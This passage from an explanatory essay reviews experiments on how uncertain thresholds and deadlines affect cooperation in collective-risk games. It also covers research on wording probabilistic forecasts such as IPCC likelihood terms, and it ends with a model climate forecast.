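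Milinski and others also used the game to study distance in time. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes a version in which groups that reached the target earned an extra €45 for each player. Most groups succeeded when players would receive this money the next day. Fewer than half did when players had to wait seven weeks, and none did when the money would go toward planting trees for later generations. This effect is much larger than the surveys found, though the tree-planting version combines a later reward with a reward for other people.

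### Why an uncertain threshold makes free riding pay

In a 2012 experiment, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that uncertainty about the size of the loss hardly affected cooperation, but that cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much they had to do to avoid the disaster. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they measured how much uncertainty about this threshold it takes to make cooperation collapse.

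In the experiment, 500 students played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1, and give them to the group. Each chip given paid every player in the group €0.05. If the group gave fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost €15. The average threshold was always 150, so a group could be sure of avoiding this loss only if its members bought some €1 chips.

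Suppose everyone knows the threshold is exactly 150 and each player has promised 15 chips. If the others keep their promises, a player who holds back one expensive chip ends up worse off, because they save €1 but give up the €0.05 it would have earned and cause everyone, including themselves, to lose €15.

If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the player who buys it (1% of €15), and the €0.05 payment brings the benefit to €0.20. The chip costs €1, so the player loses €0.80 by buying it. But it is worth €0.20 to each of the ten players, or €2 in all, so everyone would gain if everyone bought one.

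The narrower the range, the more each chip reduces the risk. If the range is 10 chips wide, one chip cuts the chance of disaster by a tenth, which is worth €1.50 to its buyer. The break-even width is

X ÷ (c − b) = 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips

where X is the loss, c the price of an expensive chip and b the payment each player gets from it. Theory therefore predicts that cooperation is possible when the range is narrower than about 16 chips and unravels when it is wider. The students behaved very much like that.

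| Where the threshold could lie | What one more expensive chip saves its buyer in expected loss | Groups that made sure of avoiding disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15, if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None | 18% |

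The six groups that fell short in the 145-to-155 game still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the three games with wider ranges, only one of the thirty groups reduced its risk at all, and it did so by seven percentage points.

The formula also explains why uncertainty about the loss matters so little. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, the average is still €15, so a player who cares about averages faces the same choice as before. A larger average loss does matter. At €150, the break-even width would be about 158 chips, so players could in theory cooperate even if the threshold lay anywhere from 100 to 200. Because extinction is so large a loss, a vague threshold need not prevent cooperation against an existential threat. In practice, governments would have to believe the threat was real, and each would still weigh its own small effect on the odds against the certain cost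 of acting.

At a steady rate of emissions, a threshold can be converted into a date, as with the carbon budget for 1.5 °C. In 2022 David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated that the Atlantic circulation would tip at about 4 °C of warming, with a range from 1.4 °C to 8 °C. That is proportionally far wider than the experiment's range of 145 to 155, though how wide a range must be to break down cooperation depends on the costs and losses in each case.

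### Whether better warnings would help

Barrett and Dannenberg's result suggests that scientists could restore cooperation by narrowing the range. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) with 240 people in Australia, who played in groups of six over ten rounds. Some groups knew they had to raise $120. Others knew only that the target was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups unexpectedly received a warning that narrowed the range.

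| What groups knew about the target | Average raised | Groups that raised at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% |

The precise warning seems to have helped, while the loose one seems to have made little difference. But with only ten groups in each condition, even the gap between 30% and 70% could be due to chance. Just two of the ten groups with the precise warning raised the $132 that would have made them safe. Scientists are also far from being able to give such a warning for the Atlantic circulation, since most specialists do not yet trust the signals.

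Groups that never learned the range more exactly still raised 85% as much as those that knew the target, so "collapse" is a strong word for the drop in giving. A simple model of self-interest predicted that they would raise only about $11. People still contribute when the danger is uncertain, but less than the amount that would keep them safe.

In all these games the players knew the range and knew that every value in it was equally likely. In 2015 Dannenberg and other colleagues reported a version in which players were not told the odds of each threshold, and this hurt cooperation more than when the threshold was uncertain but the odds were known. Vagueness about a real threat is closer to that version, because experts disagree about the range itself.

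### When the end date is uncertain

An uncertain end date has a different effect from an uncertain threshold. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, kept the target at 120 units, the individual fair share at 20 and the chance of disaster at 90%, but varied what players knew about the game's length. Some groups knew it would last ten rounds. Others knew it would have a one-in-three chance of ending after each round from the eighth on, and the rest knew it would have a one-in-five chance from the sixth on. The average length was ten rounds in every case.

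Players paid earlier when the length of the game was uncertain, and the more uncertain it was, the earlier they paid. Over 65% of groups succeeded when they knew the length, and about as many did when it was slightly uncertain, but fewer succeeded when it was very uncertain.

The rules explain much of this. A group that knows it has ten rounds needs to contribute 12 units a round, half of the maximum of 24. To be safe by the eighth round it needs 15 a round, and by the sixth it needs 20, so almost everyone must contribute the maximum from the start, before anybody knows whether the others will do the same. Planning for the tenth round, the average end, is also risky, because 56% of the slightly uncertain games and 59% of the very uncertain ones would be expected to end before then.

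An uncertain end also led more players to pay well above or well below the fair share, and the groups that succeeded were mostly those in which people matched what the others had paid in the previous round. Each condition had only 12 to 15 groups, so the lower success rate under great uncertainty may be partly luck, but the shift towards early payment appeared in both successful and failed groups. A theoretical paper, *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, reaches the conclusion in its title.

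People who do not know how much they must do are therefore tempted to leave it to others, while those unsure only of the deadline tend to start sooner. The second group fails mainly when the work is too great to finish by the earliest possible date.

### Deadlines and delay

A known date has a drawback too, because people can work out how long they can delay. In the simulations of *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, the most successful players paid their fair share as late as the rules allowed. A player who owes €20 and can pay at most €4 a round needs five rounds, so they would pay nothing until the sixth round of ten. This leaves no slack, so the plan fails if one player miscounts or loses faith in the others.

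Interim deadlines reduce the delay. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which Milinski's team added a smaller target that groups had to meet by the halfway point of the game. Payments rose as that point approached, fell sharply and then rose again, and groups were modestly more likely to reach the final target. Britain's five-year carbon budgets use the same idea.

Research on ordinary tasks gives mixed support to the idea that distant dates weaken action. In 2002, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that students with evenly spaced deadlines for proofreading work found more errors than students with a single deadline at the end. Students who set their own deadlines came in between. But in a field experiment that Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman published in 2020, deadlines did not raise the number of students who finished their tasks, although many students wanted them.

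In a 2022 New Zealand study, the economist Stephen Knowles and colleagues invited people to fill in a short survey that would earn money for charity, and gave them a week, a month or no deadline. The invitation without a deadline drew the most replies, and the one with a month drew the fewest. Perhaps a distant deadline makes a task seem less urgent, while people take a request without one to mean they should act now. The survey took only minutes, so the main risk was that people would forget it, which is not why governments neglect pandemics.

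Government offices also leave things until the deadline. American federal agencies generally lose money they have not committed by 30 September, when the budget year ends. The economists Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found in 2017 that agencies spent about five times as much on contracts in the last week of the budget year as in an average week during the rest of the year, and that the computer projects they bought in that week were of lower quality.

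### From students to governments

A few experiments have tested serving politicians. In 2018 Lior Sheffer and colleagues reported giving decision tasks to politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors as other citizens, and more inclined to keep putting resources into a failing plan. Barnfield cites later work by Sheffer's team which found that politicians put the short term first if they believe voters want them to. Barnfield's own respondents cared more about how many lives a policy would save than about when it would save them, so some politicians may be misjudging voters.

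*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Between the surveys, a majority of Republican officials came to support government oversight, which Democratic officials already favoured. The surveys did not test the effect of dates, and other things also changed that year, but the shift followed the release of a product officials could try themselves.

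Survey experiments are a poor guide to how governments act. They measure what people say after reading one paragraph, while a real date reaches voters many times, alongside arguments against it. Their null results are still useful to anyone planning a campaign around a date. Players in the games are mostly students who risk a few euros for an hour, and no game can make them wait 40 years. They also don't have to satisfy a party, a treasury and the industries that would bear the cost, as a minister does.

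The incentives created by an uncertain threshold, however, do not depend on who the players are or how wise they are. A government that cuts emissions pays the whole cost, shares the benefit with everyone and barely changes the odds of crossing a tipping point. In the games, groups facing an uncertain threshold pledge less than they say is needed and then contribute less than they pledged, much as countries have done under the Paris Agreement.

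The argument is weaker when a country keeps the benefits of its own spending. Iceland gains from preparing its ports and farms for a colder climate whatever other countries do, and it began without a date. Cooperation on AI is probably harder than cooperation in the games. A player who holds back gives up at most a few euros, while a company that expects to build superintelligence first would give up a fortune, and it may find holding back harder the closer it thinks superintelligence is.

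Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, argues that a treaty can easily coordinate countries when everyone knows where a threshold lies and avoiding it is worth much more than it costs, but that coordination typically collapses when they do not. Because a treaty cannot then rely on fear of crossing the threshold, Barrett and Dannenberg propose a penalty that people impose themselves. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on the ozone layer, restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed outside it. Joining was therefore in a country's interest whether or not its government knew how much damage the ozone layer could take.

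## How to word an uncertain date

Scientists often cannot make a forecast more certain, but they can choose how to word the uncertainty. Psychologists have tested many of these wordings, mostly on climate forecasts. One of those forecasts predicted about 2 °C of global warming around 2065, and forecasters could word it in nearly every way that readers come across.

### A range of amounts or a range of years

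A warming forecast is a set of possible temperature paths. A forecaster can report how much warming the paths show by a given year (between 1.6 °C and 2.4 °C by 2065) or when they reach a given level of warming (2 °C at some point between 2054 and 2083).

*When, not if* (Ballard and Lewandowsky, 2015) showed people forecasts of temperature, sea level, ocean acidity and Arctic sea ice, worded either as a range of amounts or as a range of years. People who saw the range of years judged the threat more serious and were more likely to support action against it. The experiment recruited 324 American adults and counted the 189 who passed its attention checks. *Uncertainty as knowledge* (Lewandowsky, Ballard and Pancost, 2015) explains that a range of amounts invites wishful thinking because a hopeful reader can settle on the lowest figure, whereas with a range of years the warming arrives in every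 case.

The result did not hold up when Sleeth-Keppler, Lewandowsky and colleagues, a team that included both original researchers, ran two new experiments for *Does 'When' really feel more certain than 'If'?* (2019). The original study gave people who saw the range of amounts an introduction of about 270 words and the others one of about 120, so the team shortened the introductions. Among 513 Americans, the choice of range made no significant difference to how certain or concerned people were. Changing the forecast date from the 2060s to about 2035 made no significant difference either.

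The second experiment used five invented diseases and 214 people. On a nine-point scale, average concern was 5.78 when the wording gave a range of years and 5.73 when it gave a range of amounts. The data were about 11 times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one. Sleeth-Keppler and colleagues recommend treating the two wordings as equivalent, and add that the range of years at least does no harm.

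A range of years can mislead, however, because it presents the event as certain. That is fair when every plausible emissions path reaches 2 °C, but if governments cut emissions fast enough, some paths never reach it and have no year to report. For the Atlantic circulation, a range would assume a collapse that may never happen. For the asteroid 2024 YR4, by contrast, astronomers knew the exact day it might hit Earth but not whether it would.

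One related finding still stands, though it appears only in a conference abstract. *When, not if* (Lewandowsky and Ballard, 2014) reports that players in a simulated economy spent more on prevention when they were unsure of a disaster's timing than when they were unsure of its size. This agrees with the collective-risk game in which players contributed earlier if they did not know when the game would end.

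### When a wide range means more damage

Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) argue in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* that uncertainty, which politicians often cite as a reason to wait, is a reason to worry more, because damage grows faster than warming. Suppose damage rises with the square of the temperature, so that 3 °C of warming does 9 units of damage. If warming is equally likely to be 2 °C or 4 °C, the average is still 3 °C, but the average damage is (4 + 16) ÷ 2 = 10 units, because the extra degree adds 7 units while one degree less saves only 5. If warming is equally likely to be 1 °C or 5 °C, the average damage is 13 units.

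In their simulation, average warming stayed at 3 °C while its standard deviation grew from 0.5 °C to 2.5 °C. Average damage rose from 9.27 to 14.83 units, and the chance of warming above 5 °C rose from 0.06% to 14.5%.

The argument assumes that damage keeps accelerating, which is doubtful for an existential threat because extinction cannot become twice as bad. If all the harm came from crossing a single threshold, uncertainty would raise the risk when the threshold was well above the expected value, as it is for any catastrophe that specialists think improbable, but could lower it when the threshold was close to the expected value or below it. In the same simulation, for example, the wider spread cut the chance of exceeding 3 °C from 46.4% to 36.5%. The argument also holds the average fixed, whereas new evidence usually changes both the average and the spread.

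Sea walls are a simpler example of why experts should publish the range. If engineers expect the sea to rise by 0.5 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.36 metres, Lewandowsky and colleagues calculate that they must raise the walls by about 1 metre to keep the risk of flooding the same. An engineer who knew only the best estimate would raise them by 0.5 metres. Erich Fischer, a climate scientist at ETH Zurich, defends the average of many models as a "simpler" message in Carbon Brief's *Limiting global warming to 2C would not 'rule out' extreme impacts*. The average is simpler, but it leaves out the range, which the engineer most needs.

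### What "likely" means to readers

Many organisations describe probabilities with a fixed set of words. The table compares the IPCC's scale with the one American intelligence agencies use.

| Term | IPCC | American intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain, or almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not, or roughly even | 33–66% | 45–55% |
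| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely, or remote | 0–1% | 1–5% |

American intelligence analysts would call a 40% chance "unlikely", while the IPCC would call it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's categories also overlap, so "likely" covers any probability from 66% to 100%.

Few readers know either scale. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* reports a survey by Budescu, Por and colleagues, who asked people in 24 countries what probability eight sentences from IPCC reports were meant to convey. Across almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, people in every sample read the probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely" to mean about 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

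Printing the numbers inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", helped everywhere. For the most extreme terms, it doubled the share of readers' interpretations that matched the IPCC's meaning. The comparison group had the IPCC's table for converting terms to numbers, so a table elsewhere in the report is a poor substitute. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* also concludes that such a table helps only slightly.

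Another remedy is to redefine the words to match ordinary usage. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built such a scale from survey answers. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, found that around 40% of readers' interpretations matched this scale, against 26% for the IPCC's, so most still did not match. Patients and doctors may also use the words differently from readers of climate reports. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of medical studies, found an average interpretation of 84% for "very likely".

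### "Unlikely", "a small probability" and "could"

Two phrases can convey the same probability and still leave different impressions. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people in Britain. In one, people took "unlikely" to mean about 19% and "a small probability" about 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. But when they had to complete a sentence about a possible flood, 91% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why it would not happen, such as the distance to the river, compared with 43% of those who read "a small probability".

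The word "unlikely" also made scientists seem to disagree. People imagined a climate scientist discussing a 3 °C rise in a televised discussion. When the scientist called the rise "unlikely", 53% thought the scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 26% when the scientist said it had "a small probability". Asked to pick an "unlikely" sea-level rise from a graph, 61% chose a value outside the range the models gave.

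A later experiment attributed four versions of one forecast to the IPCC and asked how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree.

| Wording | Average answer |
|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3 °C | 42 |
| There is a small probability that warming will reach 3 °C | 59 |
| There is a 10–33% probability that warming will reach 3 °C | 62 |
| It is likely that warming will not reach 3 °C | 40 |

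The wording did not change how concerned people were in that experiment, though in another "a small probability" caused more concern. The effect on perceived agreement shrank or vanished when the forecast was higher than people already expected. Juanchich and colleagues did not test officials. In an earlier role-playing experiment (Juanchich, 2020), people who read the positive wording were less likely to skip a precaution they needed. Participants found the negative wording more useful for deciding, even though it led them to worse decisions.

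Forecasters who want to avoid "unlikely" often write "could", which has a different fault. *It can become 5 °C warmer* (Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle, 2018) reports five experiments in which people used "can", "could" and "may" for the highest values in a forecast, however improbable those values were. Readers nevertheless think an outcome that "can" happen has a substantial chance. The 2023 headlines saying that the Atlantic current could collapse as early as 2025 invited this mistake.

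### What vague categories cost

Intelligence agencies often defend expressing probabilities in words by arguing that numbers suggest more precision than anyone has. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this on 888,328 numerical forecasts from 1,832 people in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. They sorted each forecast into a category, replaced it with the category's midpoint and scored it again. If a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it does not happen, the Brier score is 0.0004. With only two categories, "probably" and "probably not", the 2% becomes 25% and the score becomes 0.0625, more than 150 times as bad.

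The table shows how much the typical question's score worsened.

| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The agencies' seven terms | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Three, such as low, moderate and high confidence | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two, as in "we judge that" | 22.1% | 141.7% |

Rounding to the agencies' own seven terms therefore lost little information, while rounding to two or three categories lost much of what the best forecasters knew. These forecasts looked an average of 76 days ahead, so they don't show that anyone can tell 5% from 6% over twenty years. But a fivefold difference is worth keeping. On the American scale, the nuclear specialists' 5% and the superforecasters' 1% are both "remote", which hides their disagreement.

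Officials also worry that decision makers will trust a number too much. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave 407 national security professionals the same kinds of decisions, with probabilities in words or in numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information first. Gathering more information is usually wise before a military raid, but for a threat with a long lead time it could cause a government to start its defences too late.

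Numbers did, however, make the professionals more overconfident when they estimated probabilities themselves, especially those who were least accurate. Training may help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved judgments in a study of 1,894 national security officials.

A number also doesn't show how good the evidence for it is. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, recommend separating the probability of an event from the analyst's confidence in that probability. A forecaster who gives nuclear catastrophe a 5% chance by 2045 should have much less confidence in that figure than in a fair coin's 50% chance of heads.

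### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Many experts fear that the public will stop believing them if they admit uncertainty. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. They added uncertainty to figures about subjects such as unemployment and migration, as a numerical range or in words, such as a note that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and their source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

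Those figures described the present, and people may expect such figures to be exact. Lauren Howe and colleagues tested forecasts of sea-level rise on a national sample of Americans in 2019. Adding a best and a worst case to the main estimate raised trust in the scientists, but adding only the worst case did not. The gain disappeared when the text also said that unpredictable storm surges made the full effects impossible to measure. *Communicating Warming Effectively*, a conference poster (Demnitz, 2018), also found that people had more trust in climate projections that included uncertainty estimates.

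Juanchich and colleagues cite conflicting studies, including some in which people took doubt as a sign of incompetence. Erik Løhre and colleagues found that readers see wide ranges as less certain, although these are more likely to contain the truth. The evidence favours a range with an upper and a lower limit over a general warning that nobody can be sure. Trust and action can also move in opposite directions. When Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues told people about the drawbacks of Covid-19 vaccines, trust rose but willingness to be vaccinated fell.

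### One forecast, worded in full

The old forecast of 2 °C around 2065 needs updating. The carbon budgets that Forster and colleagues published in 2026, divided by present emissions, give earlier dates, and a forecaster could word them like this:

> If the world goes on emitting 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, there is a 50% chance that human-caused warming will pass 2 °C by 2051. The chance is 17% by 2042 and 83% by 2068. Scientists are mainly unsure how much warming each tonne causes and how far people will cut other pollutants, such as methane. For an 83% chance of staying below 2 °C, emissions must fall steadily to zero by about 2058 if the fall starts in 2027, or by about 2048 if it starts in 2037. Scientists will publish new figures in 2027.

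The event, 2 °C of warming, is measurable, and the statement does not call it a catastrophe, which was the mistake in the twelve-year deadline. Readers also need to know what a percentage refers to, or they may mistake a current that is 51% weaker for a 50% chance of collapse. If governments cut emissions, the opening condition means that the dates no longer apply, so nobody can fairly count them as a failed prophecy.

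Each probability has its own year, so later observers can score the forecast. The words "small" and "high" have numbers attached, as Budescu recommends, and "a small probability" directs attention to the early date, whereas "unlikely" would direct it away. Giving both ends of the range seems to do little harm to trust and may increase it. It also gives planners the early tail, which they need more than the median.

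Explaining why experts disagree should keep readers from assuming a worse reason, such as a dispute over whether the planet is warming at all. The evidence is indirect. Demnitz found that people did not mistake a range of outcomes for a dispute about warming itself, but no participants read an explanation of why the range was wide.

The lead time follows from how emissions add up. If they fall in a straight line to zero, they total half of what they would have been at a constant rate, so each year of waiting takes two years off the time left for the decline. Starting in 2027 leaves about 31 years, and starting in 2037 leaves about 11. Demnitz also found that telling people about the delay between cutting emissions and slowing the warming made action seem more urgent, especially among Republicans. That is promising because deadlines on this subject have tended to put conservatives off, but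 the result comes from a single poster.

The experiments tested these elements separately. No editor would print all six sentences as a headline, so the first has to make sense alone and include the condition, event, probability and year. Even then, it would probably attract less attention online than a flat prediction.

The wording includes the date of the next update because people keep quoting forecasts after they go out of date. In 2015 the teams behind an annual climate outlook gave about a 1% chance that one of the following years would exceed 1.5 °C of warming, according to CBS News (2025). Warming passed that level in 2024. By June 2026 the United Nations' weather agency gave a 91% chance that at least one of the next five years would exceed 1.5 °C, according to PINA's *Global temperatures set to stay near record levels* (2026).
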